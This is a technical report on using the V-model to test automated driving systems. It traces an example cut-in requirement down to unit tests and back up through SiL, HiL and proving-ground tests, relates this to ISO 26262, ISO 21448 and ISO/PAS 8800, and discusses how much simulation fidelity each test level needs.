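# The V-model in automated driving: matching simulation fidelity to test levels and tracing tests to requirements

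## What the V-model is and how automated driving is tested

The V-model is a scheme for developing complex technical products in which each specification step has a matching test step. It is named after its V-shaped diagram. Engineers start on the left arm, dividing the product into smaller and smaller parts and specifying what each part must do. They build the parts at the bottom, then test and join them in stages up the right arm, from the smallest parts to the complete product. Each test stage is drawn level with the specification on the left that it tests against. Car makers develop their electronics this way, and ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, follows the same structure.

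Consider a car with a system that drives it on the highway without anyone supervising. Among other things, the system must avoid a collision when a slower car from the next lane cuts in ahead. At the top of the left arm, the manufacturer writes this down as a requirement on the whole vehicle. One step lower, engineers work out what it demands of the sensors, the driving computer and the brakes: how early the radar has to report the other car, say, or how quickly the computer has to react. Lower still, programmers receive specifications for single pieces of software, such as the function that estimates whether a neighbouring car is leaving its lane. Then the climb begins. A programmer tests that function alone, and a team tests the assembled software. Others run the software on its real computer, then connect the computer to the sensors and brakes. At the top, somebody cuts in front of an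 actual car. (ISO 26262 has four of these levels: unit, component, system and vehicle.)

The V-model's pairing of specifications with tests is older than its V-shaped diagram. Kneuper (2018), in *Die geschichtliche Entwicklung des V-Modells*, traces the pairing to the first published life-cycle model for software, which Herbert Benington presented at a conference in 1956. Kneuper credits the V shape to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who used it in 1979 to make checking more prominent. However, according to *The V‐Model*, in the textbook *Model-Based System Architecture*, the shape probably emerged in the 1960s from more than one source, although no public citation from that decade seems to survive.

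The German armed forces commissioned a standard based on the V, saw a prototype in 1989 and made the finished version binding on their projects in 1991. The federal administration did the same a year later. The American engineers Kevin Forsberg and Harold Mooz presented their own version in 1991. Their V runs from user needs at the upper left to a "User-validated system" at the upper right, in the wording of *Vee (V) Model (glossary)* (2024) from SEBoK, an online reference work on systems engineering. German speakers still often use "V-Modell" to mean the government standard, although Kneuper notes that its current edition has only a loose connection to the letter V. Automotive engineers mostly mean the general shape, and the rest of this report uses the term that way.

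Critics of the V-model, many of whom favor agile development (short cycles of building and revising), object that it encourages one-way progress and squeezes testing into whatever time remains before a fixed launch date. Office software has largely moved to agile methods, but Kneuper finds V-shaped development still common for machines with built-in electronics, especially where safety standards expect it. The objection is a good one when managers treat the V as a schedule. *Vee Life Cycle Model*, by Fairley, Forsberg and colleagues, describes a version in which users keep checking the design while it is still on the left arm. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (Steimle, Menzel and Maurer, 2021) treats the phases of testing as a rough framework, since in practice they overlap and teams return to earlier ones. The V leaves the order of work fairly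 open if it is used to show which test checks which specification.

Verification and validation recur at every level of the V. Verification is checking that a product meets its specification, and validation is checking that it is good enough for its intended use. A diagram from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, pairs verification with the question "Did we build it right?" and validation with "Did we build the right thing?". Suppose the specification for the highway system tells it to brake once the other car has completely crossed the lane marking. The software may do exactly that in every test and so pass verification. It would still drive poorly, because a careful human eases off as soon as the other car starts to drift across. The mistake is in the requirement, so only validation reveals it. Kneuper regrets that most V-shaped schemes leave out the validation of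 requirements altogether, which makes it easy to pass every test on the right arm and still build the wrong car.

### Automated driving systems, scenarios and test cases

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while engaged, without a human supervising. The usual classification, SAE J3016, has six levels, from no automation (level 0) to full automation (level 5), and systems at level 3 and above count as ADSs. Below level 3, functions such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, assist a driver who stays responsible. Researchers often use the term more loosely. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, also uses "ADS" for driver assistance because the test set-ups are much the same.

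Developers build an ADS for an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it should work. For the highway system, this might be divided highways at up to 130 km/h without snow. The ODD limits what has to be tested. Developers don't have to show that the system can handle a cut-in on an icy village street, but they do have to show that it will not drive there.

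Engineers describe situations within the ODD as scenarios, which specify the road, the conditions, the road users and how they behave over time. Steimle and colleagues adopt three degrees of detail. A functional scenario uses ordinary language, such as "a slower car moves from the neighbouring lane into the automated car's lane". A logical scenario gives ranges of numbers, such as a speed of 15 to 30 metres per second for the other car and a gap of 10 to 80 metres when it enters the lane. A concrete scenario gives each quantity a single value, such as 30 metres per second (108 km/h) for the automated car, 20 metres per second for the other car and a gap of 25 metres. In this example the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second, so without braking the cars touch after 2.5 seconds.

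A scenario becomes a test case once somebody adds at least one pass/fail criterion, such as "the cars do not touch" or "the gap never falls below five metres". Many engineers write the criteria into the scenario, but Steimle and colleagues argue for keeping them separate, which lets the same cut-in scenario serve tests with different purposes. Steimle and colleagues also say that a criterion needs a period in which it applies. If the system is switched on halfway through the scenario, its braking should not be judged before that moment.

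### Why road driving alone cannot supply the evidence

Showing that an ADS is safe by driving it and counting crashes takes many miles, because human drivers cause few deaths per mile. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving a convincing comparison would take in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND. Their benchmark is the 2013 rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

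Start with the kindest case, in which the test cars never kill anyone. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile and R = 1 − F the chance of getting through that mile without one. The chance of n such miles in a row is Rⁿ. If F were as high as the benchmark, a long enough clean run would be very unlikely, and a developer who has one can reject that rate with confidence C, where C = 1 − Rⁿ. Solving for the distance gives

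n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For a tiny F, ln(R) is almost exactly −F. At 95% confidence the formula therefore simplifies to n = ln(20) / F, or 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), which is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, the distance is still about 64 million miles.

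If one person dies during the test, the distance needed for 95% confidence rises to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than only show that it is below a threshold, the developer has to keep the cars driving until about 96 people have died. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

The figure of 275 million miles is rough and depends on the benchmark, though the following adjustments don't change its order of magnitude. The benchmark of 1.09 per 100 million miles counts deaths, and some crashes kill several people, so the rate of fatal crashes is lower and the distance needed to beat it is longer. The benchmark also covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles. Highways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, and if the benchmark rate for a highway system were half as high, the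 system would need twice the miles. But the American rate had risen to about 1.20 by 2024, which would reduce the distance to 250 million miles.

Road driving can provide evidence about less severe outcomes, such as injuries and minor crashes, within a reasonable time. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and some four million miles without an injury is enough to show a lower rate with 95% confidence. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles in six years; driverless taxi fleets have since driven many times that. But those miles come largely from cars already carrying passengers in ordinary traffic, which is late to discover that a system is not safe enough. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that on-road testing exposes other road users to the failures that the tests should find.

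Software updates make this harder because the formula works only if F stays the same over the whole distance, and an update may change F. Suppose the developer of the highway system releases new software every three months. The hundred cars drive about 5.5 million miles between releases. If nobody dies in that time, the developer can claim, at 95% confidence, a rate below 55 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about fifty times the human rate. Miles driven before an update still have some value as evidence if the developer can show that the update does not affect, for example, how the car brakes for a cut-in. But the developer needs evidence for that too, and cannot get it by waiting for fatal crashes.

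Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, repeat the name "approval trap" for this problem. They and many others try to escape it by testing selected scenarios instead of counting miles. Most highway miles are uneventful and would not distinguish a good system from a mediocre one, but a test case with a close cut-in might. One calculation that they cite gives 10³¹ possible test cases for a single set of scenarios, and 120 million after a method for reducing the number. They warn against taking such figures too literally, since much depends on how finely each parameter is divided. Still, if each of the 120 million test cases lasted 30 seconds, one test car would need 114 years of continuous driving, while a thousand simulations running in parallel in real time would finish in six weeks.

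### From desktop simulation to the public road

Besides being fast, simulation lets engineers start testing before a prototype or even the final computer exists, reuse the same models, and avoid injuries. A test can be partly simulated. Each element may be real, meaning the one planned for the finished car, or simulated, meaning a computer model. Steimle and colleagues add a category in between, the emulated element, which is a physical stand-in that behaves like the real one in the respects that matter, such as an inflatable car or artificial rain.

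The test object is whatever is being tested, such as a piece of software, a computer or a whole car. The test bench is the equipment and software that run the test case. Test benches are grouped by the test object and what surrounds it, and the table shows the typical combination of the two for the four "in-the-loop" methods and the two kinds of driving test. "In the loop" means that the test object's actions affect its later inputs. For example, when it brakes, the gap to the car ahead grows, and the next sensor signal reflects that.

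| Test method | What is real | What is simulated or emulated |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop (MiL) | Nothing | Driving logic, sensors, car, road and traffic |
| Software-in-the-loop (SiL) | The program code | Its computer, the sensors, car, road and traffic |
| Hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) | The car's computer with its software, sometimes other parts too | The rest of the car, the road and the traffic |
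| Vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) | The car and the ground under it | Some or all of the other road users, sometimes the entire surroundings |
| Proving ground | Car, road and weather | Often the other road users, as dummies |
| Public road | Everything around the car | At most some prototype parts in the car |

In a MiL test of the cut-in, the driving logic is itself a model, perhaps a diagram that a developer can execute on a desktop computer. The test checks whether the idea works at all. To lose a speed difference v within a gap d, the car must brake at v²/2d. For the 10 metres per second and 25 metres in the concrete scenario above, that is 2 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking. If the logic produces similar braking, it is worth turning into code.

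SiL puts that code into the loop, so ordinary programming errors can now show up, such as a function that loses track of the other car while it straddles two lanes. The code usually runs on a developer's machine or a server, which makes it easy to run thousands of copies with different gaps and speeds. However, these runs can't reveal problems that depend on the car's own computer.

In a HiL test that computer is physically present, connected to a simulator that supplies the signals it would receive in the car. Steimle and colleagues describe a bench that tests the final computer running the final software and simulates everything else, including the radar, the camera and the car's motion. The simulation has to run in real time because the computer cannot wait for a slow model, but the bench exposes delays. If the brakes respond half a second late, the 25-metre gap shrinks to 20 metres and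 the car has to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, which is harmless. With a gap of 10 metres, the same delay doubles the necessary braking from 5 to 10 metres per second squared, about the most that good tyres can deliver on dry asphalt. A desktop test that leaves out the delay would pass this system, even though it may well crash.

In ViL testing, a real car, often on an empty track, reacts to partly or wholly simulated traffic. The brakes and tyres are real, and a collision with a simulated car causes no damage. In some set-ups, the system detects real and inflatable cars through its real sensors, while a sensor model generates the signals for simulated cars. The same run can therefore give trustworthy results for braking and doubtful results for detection.

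On a proving ground, a closed test track, a driver or a remote-controlled dummy cuts in front of the car. The physics is real and engineers can repeat the manoeuvre, but testing is slow and cannot cover every combination of speed and gap. Some elements are still substitutes. An inflatable car may return a different radar echo from a steel one, and the test vehicle in Steimle and colleagues' example is an earlier model with pre-production sensors, because the new car does not exist yet.

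Other drivers on public roads cut in front of the test vehicle in ways that no engineer specified in advance. Road driving is therefore the best way to find scenarios missing from the catalogue, and it also provides measurements for checking the simulations. However, tests are hard to repeat on public roads, and near-collisions must not be staged there.

Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a label like "hardware-in-the-loop" does not specify which components are real, and two benches with the same label can differ a great deal. The HiL bench above has two models of the car's motion, a simple one that treats the car roughly as a bicycle and a more elaborate one with all four wheels. Each choice gives a different test bench configuration, which is the particular set of models, hardware and parameter values used for one test case. A test method is also not tied to one test level. The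 level is the size of the thing under test, and a developer can put the complete driving software through a SiL test long before anyone has assembled a car.

Every method that replaces part of the real world with a simulation introduces a reality gap, a difference between what happens in simulation and in the matching real situation. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways this gap can make test results wrong. A simulation that is easier than reality gives false confidence, as in the test without the half-second delay. A simulation that is harder than reality gives false alarms. For example, if the radar model loses a merging car more often than the real radar does, engineers spend weeks trying to fix a fault that exists only in the simulator. Making one component more realistic does not guarantee more accurate test results, because the error may lie elsewhere.

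Engineers therefore have to decide how much fidelity each test level needs, where fidelity means how accurately a model reproduces chosen properties of the real thing. In the cut-in, the model without a delay is good enough at 25 metres but misleading at 10, so engineers also have to consider each model's validity domain, the range of conditions in which somebody has shown it to be accurate enough. They also need traceability, which means recorded links from each requirement to its tests and results and back. A supplier may measure the half-second delay on its own bench, with one version of the software, months before the manufacturer has to show that the car avoids the collision. Unless the measurement is linked to the collision-avoidance requirement and to that software version, the manufacturer cannot tell whether it is still valid after the next update.

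## Deriving the tests for each level from a vehicle requirement

"No collision when a car cuts in" is a reasonable wish, but nobody can test it as it stands, because some cut-ins end in a collision whatever the system does. If the other car is 10 metres per second slower and enters the lane 3 metres ahead, even perfect brakes cannot prevent the impact. The manufacturer has to decide which cut-ins its car must cope with. Suppose it writes the following requirement:

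*If a car that is up to 10 metres per second slower crosses the lane marking at least 20 metres ahead on dry asphalt, the automated car keeps a distance of at least 2 metres and brakes no harder than 6 metres per second squared.*

The numbers are illustrative, but a real requirement also specifies the limits on the scenario, when timing starts, and the criteria for passing.

### Breaking down the requirement

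At the next level down, engineers work out which functions the car needs to meet this requirement and how well each must work. *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a 2019 guide by Wood, Robbel and colleagues from eleven companies including BMW, Intel and Baidu, divides normal driving into seven capabilities. Four of them are perceiving relevant objects, predicting what they will do, making a collision-free and lawful plan, and carrying it out. For the cut-in, these four are detecting, predicting, planning and braking.

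The four functions share a time budget. At the end, 2 of the 20 metres must remain. Slowing by 10 metres per second at 6 metres per second squared takes up 10² / (2 × 6) = 8.3 metres of the gap. That leaves 9.7 metres for the system to react, and since the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second, full braking has to start within 0.97 seconds of the crossing. The engineers divide 0.9 seconds among the functions and keep the rest in reserve.

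| Step on the left arm | Sample requirement | Test on the right arm |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle behaviour | At least 2 metres remain after a cut-in at 20 metres with a speed difference of 10 m/s | A remote-controlled dummy cuts in on a proving ground, and simulations cover other gaps and speeds |
| Function: detect | The system reports the other car's position within 0.3 s of the crossing | Engineers replay sensor recordings of real cut-ins |
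| Function: predict | It classes the car as entering the lane within another 0.2 s | SiL runs with lane changes, including cars that only touch the marking |
| Function: plan | It issues a brake command within another 0.1 s | SiL runs of the whole cut-in |
| Function: brake | Full braking takes effect within another 0.3 s | Braking tests with the real brakes |
| Hardware | The driving computer completes each processing cycle within 0.1 s at its highest permitted temperature | The computer runs under full load in a climate chamber |
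| Integrated software | The modules together need at most 0.6 s from the crossing to the brake command | HiL runs on the real computer |
| Software unit | For a closing speed of 10 m/s and 18 metres of usable distance, the braking function returns 2.78 m/s² | A developer calls the function with fixed inputs |

The formula behind the unit test, v²/2d, is undefined when d is zero, so the developer also has to specify what the function returns when the other car is already inside the two-metre margin. The hardest permitted braking would be a sensible choice. The allowance for the brakes has to account for braking force building up gradually. If the deceleration rises evenly over 0.4 seconds, the car loses about as much distance as it would from a 0.2-second delay before full braking, which leaves 0.1 seconds for the brake command to reach the brakes.

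Passing every test at one level does not guarantee a pass at the next. Suppose the detection, prediction and planning modules each run ten times a second on unsynchronised clocks. A detection may wait up to 0.1 seconds before the prediction module picks it up, and a prediction may wait just as long for the planner. The whole chain can then take 1.1 seconds, and the gap closes to 0.7 metres. Each module still meets its own requirement, so the problem first appears when the modules run together.

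A manufacturer can divide the time budget differently, using a faster computer to make up for slow brakes or faster brakes to make up for a slow computer. But if the brake supplier later reports 0.4 seconds instead of 0.3, the reserve of 0.07 seconds does not cover the extra 0.1, and someone has to reopen the requirements for the other functions. The four teams can easily forget this if each has received only its own number.

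*A Taxonomy for Quality in Simulation-based Development and Testing* (Schütt, Steimle and colleagues, 2022) describes how a scenario starts out functional in the concept phase and becomes concrete through development and testing. The obvious first choice of concrete values is exactly 20 metres and 10 metres per second. With a reaction time of 0.9 seconds, the car stops with 2.7 metres to spare. A few runs outside the required range are also worthwhile because they show how the car fails. At 17 metres, it hits the other car at 2 metres per second, which causes a dent. A system that did not brake at all below 20 metres would also meet the requirement but would be far more dangerous.

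### What ISO 26262 requires at each level

ISO 26262 covers only part of the table because it deals with functional safety, which means protection against hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 4* (2018), which covers whole systems, explicitly excludes nominal performance, or how well a fault-free system does its job. Tests under ISO 26262 therefore deal with faults such as a broken cable, a failing chip or a programming error at the moment the other car cuts in.

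The standard divides its four test levels into smaller steps. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) has three for software. Developers show that each unit does what its design specifies, then that the integrated units work together as the software architecture intends, and then that the embedded software meets its safety requirements in the environment of the computer that will run it. Part 4 continues with three rounds of integration:

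- At the hardware-software level, developers show that the program and the computer work together, including what happens when the program hangs.
- At the system level, they connect the sensors, computer and brakes and show that the safety mechanisms work across all of them.
- At the vehicle level, they install the system in the car and show that it works alongside the others, such as stability control.

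Safety validation comes last, when developers have to provide evidence that the finished car achieves its safety goals and that the safety concept was suitable. According to the consultancy Kugler Maag, the integration tests have to demonstrate performance, effectiveness and robustness. Kugler Maag also warns that without an overall strategy, several groups often test the same aspect while nobody tests some important combination.

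How strict this process must be depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A to D, with D the strictest. Developers assign an ASIL to each hazard based on how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how well those involved could still control it. Because an ADS has no supervising driver who could step in, many of its hazards are graded closer to D.

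Many of these tests use fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause a fault and check how the system reacts. In a HiL test of the cut-in, they might cut off the radar's messages just as the other car crosses the lane marking. Suppose the system needs 0.1 seconds to notice the loss and then brakes using the camera alone. The total reaction time rises to 1.0 seconds and the remaining gap falls to 1.7 metres. The cars don't touch, but the gap is less than the required 2 metres, so the manufacturer has to decide whether that margin also applies after a fault.

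Engineers also have to test that no safety reaction occurs when nothing is wrong. A monitor's settings are usable only if they pass both this test and the fault-injection tests. A monitor that reports a radar failure after one missing message passes every fault-injection test, but it may also trigger several times on an ordinary drive. If it waits for ten missing messages, it will hardly ever raise a false alarm, but it may react too slowly to the cut-in.

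The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current, though ISO has marked Part 6 for revision. A third edition has reached the second working draft. The comment periods for the new Part 4 and for *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, which contains the vocabulary, closed on 3 March 2026. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the testing company UL did not expect publication before 2027. Even 2027 looks early, since a working draft normally still has to pass a committee stage and a public enquiry.

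### Hazards without a fault

Now suppose that nothing is broken and the radar performs to its data sheet, but a lorry is driving next to the slower car and their echoes merge. The system detects a single object in the neighbouring lane and brakes too late. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers such hazards, which it attributes to "functional insufficiencies". The merged echo is an insufficiency of performance, while the earlier example, in which the system brakes too late because it follows its specification, is an insufficiency of specification.

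ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers can treat a known hazardous scenario like any other requirement by changing the system and then testing it. An unknown hazardous scenario has no requirement on the left arm to test against. ISO 21448 therefore adds a step that the plain V lacks, in which developers search for unknown scenarios by driving on public roads or varying simulations widely. Each scenario they find becomes a new requirement on the left arm.

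The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Patel and Jung (2025), in *Simulation-based application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse*, designed a test for one case on a driving simulator with a real steering wheel and pedals. The automated car changes lanes on a highway, reaches a stretch without clear lane markings and starts to drift out of its lane. A warning sounds after 6.04 seconds, and after 7.96 seconds the system asks the driver to take over. If the driver needs more than 1.77 seconds, the takeover counts as late. If the driver does not react, the car must stop safely at the roadside. The precise limit makes the test easy to evaluate and repeat. But Patel and Jung took the 1.77 seconds from another study, and it seems short for someone using a level 3 system, who may look away from the road until the system asks for help.

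ISO 26262 covers faults. ISO 21448 excludes them, along with cyberattacks, deliberate abuse, and established functions such as airbags. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is the first full standard, and ISO began work on a draft of the second edition on 3 July 2026.

Neither standard explains where the 20 metres in the vehicle requirement should come from. The technical specification ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), helps with this question for level 3 and level 4 systems. It starts above the vehicle requirement, with how much risk is acceptable. Developers define a risk acceptance criterion and derive the safety requirements from it. During validation, they check whether the finished system meets the criterion, for example by computing collision rates.

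Suppose traffic recordings contain one cut-in at less than 20 metres for every 50,000 kilometres of highway, and the system collides in one out of every thousand such cut-ins in simulation. That would mean one collision every 50 million kilometres. If this is too many, the developer can require better performance below 20 metres or lower the permitted speed. The collision rate per cut-in is only as accurate as the simulation that produced it.

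Besides the vehicle itself, ISO/TS 5083 covers user training, instructions for rescue workers, the organisation of a robotaxi service, and monitoring and change management after the sale. All of this supplies evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO published the specification in April 2025 and had marked it for revision by 1 December of that year.

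### Where the breakdown fails

The breakdown assumes that engineers can split each requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can implement them. That works for the braking function but not for "detect" when a neural network does the detecting, as is now normal for cameras. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, since pedestrians carry umbrellas, push bicycles, sit in wheelchairs and step out from behind parked vans. Similarly, the category of a car entering the lane has to include a lorry with a ladder sticking out and a motorcycle riding along the marking. Developers instead train the network on examples, which sets its millions of parameters. A unit test can check the code that multiplies those parameters, but no single parameter corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise the motorcycle".

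The developers therefore cover part of the specification with requirements on the data. Instead of describing every motorcycle, they specify how many motorcycles the data must contain, in which weather and light, at which distances, and how precisely they must be labelled. They then test the network on examples that it has not seen in training. The number of examples they need follows from the formula for crash-free miles, n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), with cut-ins in place of miles. To show with 95% confidence that the network recognises more than 99% of cut-ins, they must test it on 299 without a miss. For 99.9%, they need 2,995.

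These numbers hold only for the mixture of cases in the test. Five kinds of vehicle, four kinds of weather and three kinds of light make 60 combinations, so 299 examples of each would come to almost 18,000. The examples also have to be independent, and 299 consecutive pictures of the same motorcycle are closer to one example than to 299. Even then, the data requirements narrow the gap in the specification but don't close it, because they can only cover conditions that somebody thought of.

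Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, point out that vehicle experts usually write the requirements while AI experts train the network. Because the two groups have different knowledge and use different terms, part of the meaning gets lost at the handover. For example, the requirement "detects vehicles at up to 150 metres" may lead to a data set in which most vehicles are within 60 metres, because most recordings look like that.

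An end-to-end network extends this difficulty to the entire table. It turns sensor data, such as camera images, directly into a driving path or commands for steering and braking, and need not contain a list of detected cars or a separate prediction. The requirements of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 seconds no longer refer to anything engineers can measure, and a single requirement of 0.6 seconds from the crossing to the brake command replaces them. If the car brakes too late, engineers cannot tell from the test whether the network detected the other car late or mispredicted its path. Some developers also train the network to output detected objects. This helps with diagnosis, but the network may still ignore a correctly detected object when it steers.

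Most of the testing then moves up to the system level, which changes what the simulation has to produce. A separate planner can run on a simple list of positions and speeds, which takes a simulator little computation to produce. The end-to-end network needs images that include rain on the lens, glare and the other car's headlights, and it needs new ones after each of its own actions. Recorded images are only partly useful because they show the road from where the recording car was, and the tested car may be in a different position if it has braked. Ullrich and colleagues list end-to-end networks as one of several permissible architectures, but the choice of architecture largely determines how many levels of the V can still be tested.

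### ISO/PAS 8800 and the data-based V-model

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the approaches of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that contain AI. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, manage their data sets through a life cycle with its own specification and checks, and argue with evidence that the remaining errors are acceptable. The specification leaves developers to justify the target values. UL's *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), the Chinese version of its forecast for the third edition of ISO 26262, lists alignment with ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 among the tasks for that edition, along with guidance on training data.

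Ullrich and colleagues propose a change to the V itself. Their "iterative data-based V-model" combines ideas from the German research project VVM, which built its V around scenarios, with Waymo's continuous safety assessment and Tesla's method of collecting data from customers' cars. One of their examples is a lidar detector, a neural network that finds objects in laser sensor measurements.

The developers begin with the ODD of the whole car, which in the example is German highways at up to 120 km/h, with other vehicles at up to 160 km/h. From this they derive a function-specific ODD, which requires the detector to find objects and free space. They then restate these demands as properties of the data in a data-specific ODD, which calls for raw lidar measurements with typical noise, a range of 150 metres and ten detections a second. Vehicle experts hand over to AI experts at this point, and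 Ullrich and colleagues make it a separate step so that both groups have to write down what they mean.

The work then splits into two branches. In one, the developers define the permissible network architectures and pick one. In the other, they specify the data, including the sensor type and mounting position, the weather, and the division into training and test data, and then generate it in simulation. The branches meet at the bottom of the V, where the developers train the network.

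On the way up there are five evaluations, and each brings the detector closer to real traffic:

1. The developers test the network on simulated data that they held back from training.
2. They collect real lidar data to the same specification, adjust the network to it and test it on real data that they held back.
3. The detector runs in a car on real roads, but nothing in the car acts on its output. This is known as silent testing or shadow mode.
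4. On a proving ground, the rest of the system uses the output.
5. The car drives on public roads within its ODD.

After release, the developers monitor the cars. If they find a serious deficiency, they repeat the process, starting from the ODD. If the deficiency is catastrophic, the approval must be withdrawn until they have finished.

The explicit steps help developers locate the mistake when a test fails. Say the detector misses a car with a boat trailer at dusk. If the data specification covers such trailers, the mistake happened when the developers generated the data. If only the data-specific ODD covers them, the data specification has a gap. If the data-specific ODD doesn't cover them either, the developers have to correct it and redo every step that follows. In the classical V, all three mistakes would show up as the same failed test.

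One weakness of the proposal is that Ullrich and colleagues only sketch the example on paper and do not report a detector developed this way. They also leave the safety argument to the user and acknowledge that following the process does not in itself make a system safe. In addition, the real data follows the same specification as the simulated data. If the specification omits spray from lorries, both data sets will probably contain too little of it, and the first two evaluations will not reveal the problem. Silent testing is the earliest stage that could reveal it, and only if the vehicle drives in rain.

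### Frequent releases

The V-model sets the order of the evidence but not the timing, so a team can work through it once in five years or once a week. This answers the objection that the V is too sequential, which carries more weight now that cars receive software updates throughout their lives. For example, Ullrich and colleagues draw Tesla's development loop as a V. Tesla runs a new network silently in customers' cars, uses more than 200 triggers to find situations in which it is probably wrong, adds those situations to the training data, retrains the network and repeats the cycle. Ullrich and colleagues also note that Tesla has not explained its safety argument for the step from silent testing to actual driving.

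Whether the reply holds depends on how much evidence each release invalidates. Suppose an update changes the prediction module, and the cut-in catalogue contains 10,000 test cases of 30 seconds. A hundred parallel SiL simulations running in real time would complete them in 50 minutes, and one HiL bench would take three and a half days. On a proving ground, at ten minutes per test, the catalogue would take 69 days without a break. A team can therefore repeat the lower levels for every release, but it has to reuse most of the track results. It can reuse them if the update does not change the brakes or their interface, and if the records show which results depended on the old prediction module.

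Researchers are trying to automate this work. *Fraunhofer IESE Accelerates Safe and Secure Software Updates for Software-Defined Vehicles*, published by the German science news service idw in December 2026, describes Mod2SDV, a project that combines automated safety engineering with virtual testing to shorten development cycles.

Learned components make it harder to reuse test results. Changing one function in conventional code leaves the other functions as they were, but retraining a network can change its behaviour for any input, including cut-ins that it handled correctly before. The old detection results are then no longer valid, although those for planning and braking may remain valid if the detector's errors stay within the limits that those tests assumed. An end-to-end network has no separate detector whose errors can be checked against such limits, so developers have to gather evidence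 for the entire driving behaviour again after each retraining.

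## Specifying the fidelity each test level needs

The tests derived from the cut-in requirement need very different simulations. A developer can test the braking function by passing it two numbers, with no simulated world. The detection function needs camera images or radar echoes that resemble real ones, and a test of the whole chain needs brakes that respond with the same delay as the real ones. The fidelity a test needs depends on the claim it supports. Engineers first write down the claim, such as "the car keeps a distance of at least 2 metres", then work out which errors in the simulation could make that claim look true when it is false.

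*Unsettled Issues in Determining Appropriate Modeling Fidelity for Automated Driving Systems Simulation* (Beiker, 2019) listed the differing requirements for sensor, vehicle, environment and driver models among the questions the industry had yet to settle. Practitioners now mostly accept that the fidelity needed depends on what is being tested. Those interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said that a simulation good enough for planning or control may still be unsuitable for perception or hardware timing.

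Demanding more fidelity at each higher test level would be a simpler rule, but it would not tell engineers how accurate each simulation has to be. *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS* (Agrawal, Zech and Vierhauser, 2024) proposes a scale of this kind for drones. Every drone goes through unit tests, simulation, hardware-in-the-loop tests and real-world flights, in that order. The order is sensible because dangerous faults then tend to appear where they do the least harm. However, fidelity needs do not always rise with test level. The detection network is a single software unit near the bottom of the V, yet it needs the most realistic images available. It needs no model of the car's motion, because it judges each image separately and its output does not move the car.

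The planner, by contrast, can run on a perfect list of positions and speeds even in a system-level test. Catapult's *Regulating and Accelerating Development of Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), a report written for the British Department for Transport, describes such a test, in which the simulator passes the lanes and the road users in the system's field of view straight to the planner. The test can show that the planner chooses a safe path when it has correct information, but not that the car avoids collisions, because in a real car the planner may receive wrong information.

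### Test levels and elements of the simulation

Engineers can specify the fidelity of each element of a simulation separately. The table does this for seven tests related to the cut-in.

| Test level and claim | Sensors | Vehicle motion | Computer timing | Other road users | Road and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software unit: the network detects cars | Accurate, because images are its only input | Unnecessary, because its output moves nothing | Unnecessary, because the claim is not about speed | Accurate in looks, arbitrary in behaviour | Accurate in looks, including glare, spray and worn markings |
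| Software unit: the braking function returns the right value | Unnecessary, because the inputs are fixed numbers | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Integrated software: prediction and planning brake for the right cars | Ideal object list, if it arrives as late as the real one | Simple model, because the car brakes in a straight line | A fixed delay for each module | Scripted path, because the other car moves first | Lane layout and grip |
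| Hardware with software: the computer responds in time | Simple content, but the real format, rate and amount of data | Simple model that runs in real time | The real computer | A realistic number, because each object takes computing time | Idealised |
| System: the planner chooses safe paths | Perfect object lists, because the claim assumes correct detection | Simple model, as long as manoeuvres stay gentle | A fixed delay | Reactive, because the planner's choices affect them | Lane layout and grip |
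| System: the complete system avoids collisions | Physical signals or realistic patterns of error | Accurate up to the hardest braking and steering in the test | Measured delays, including those of the brakes | Reactive | Grip and slope, and looks if the test simulates camera images |
| Whole vehicle: the car meets the requirement on a proving ground | Real | Real | Real | Dummies that look right to the camera and the radar | Real, but only for that day's weather |

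At the hardware-software level, the simulated traffic can look crude, but there has to be enough of it. If the simulator supplies three cars when a real traffic jam contains sixty, the computer has less to process and responds faster in the test than it will on the road.

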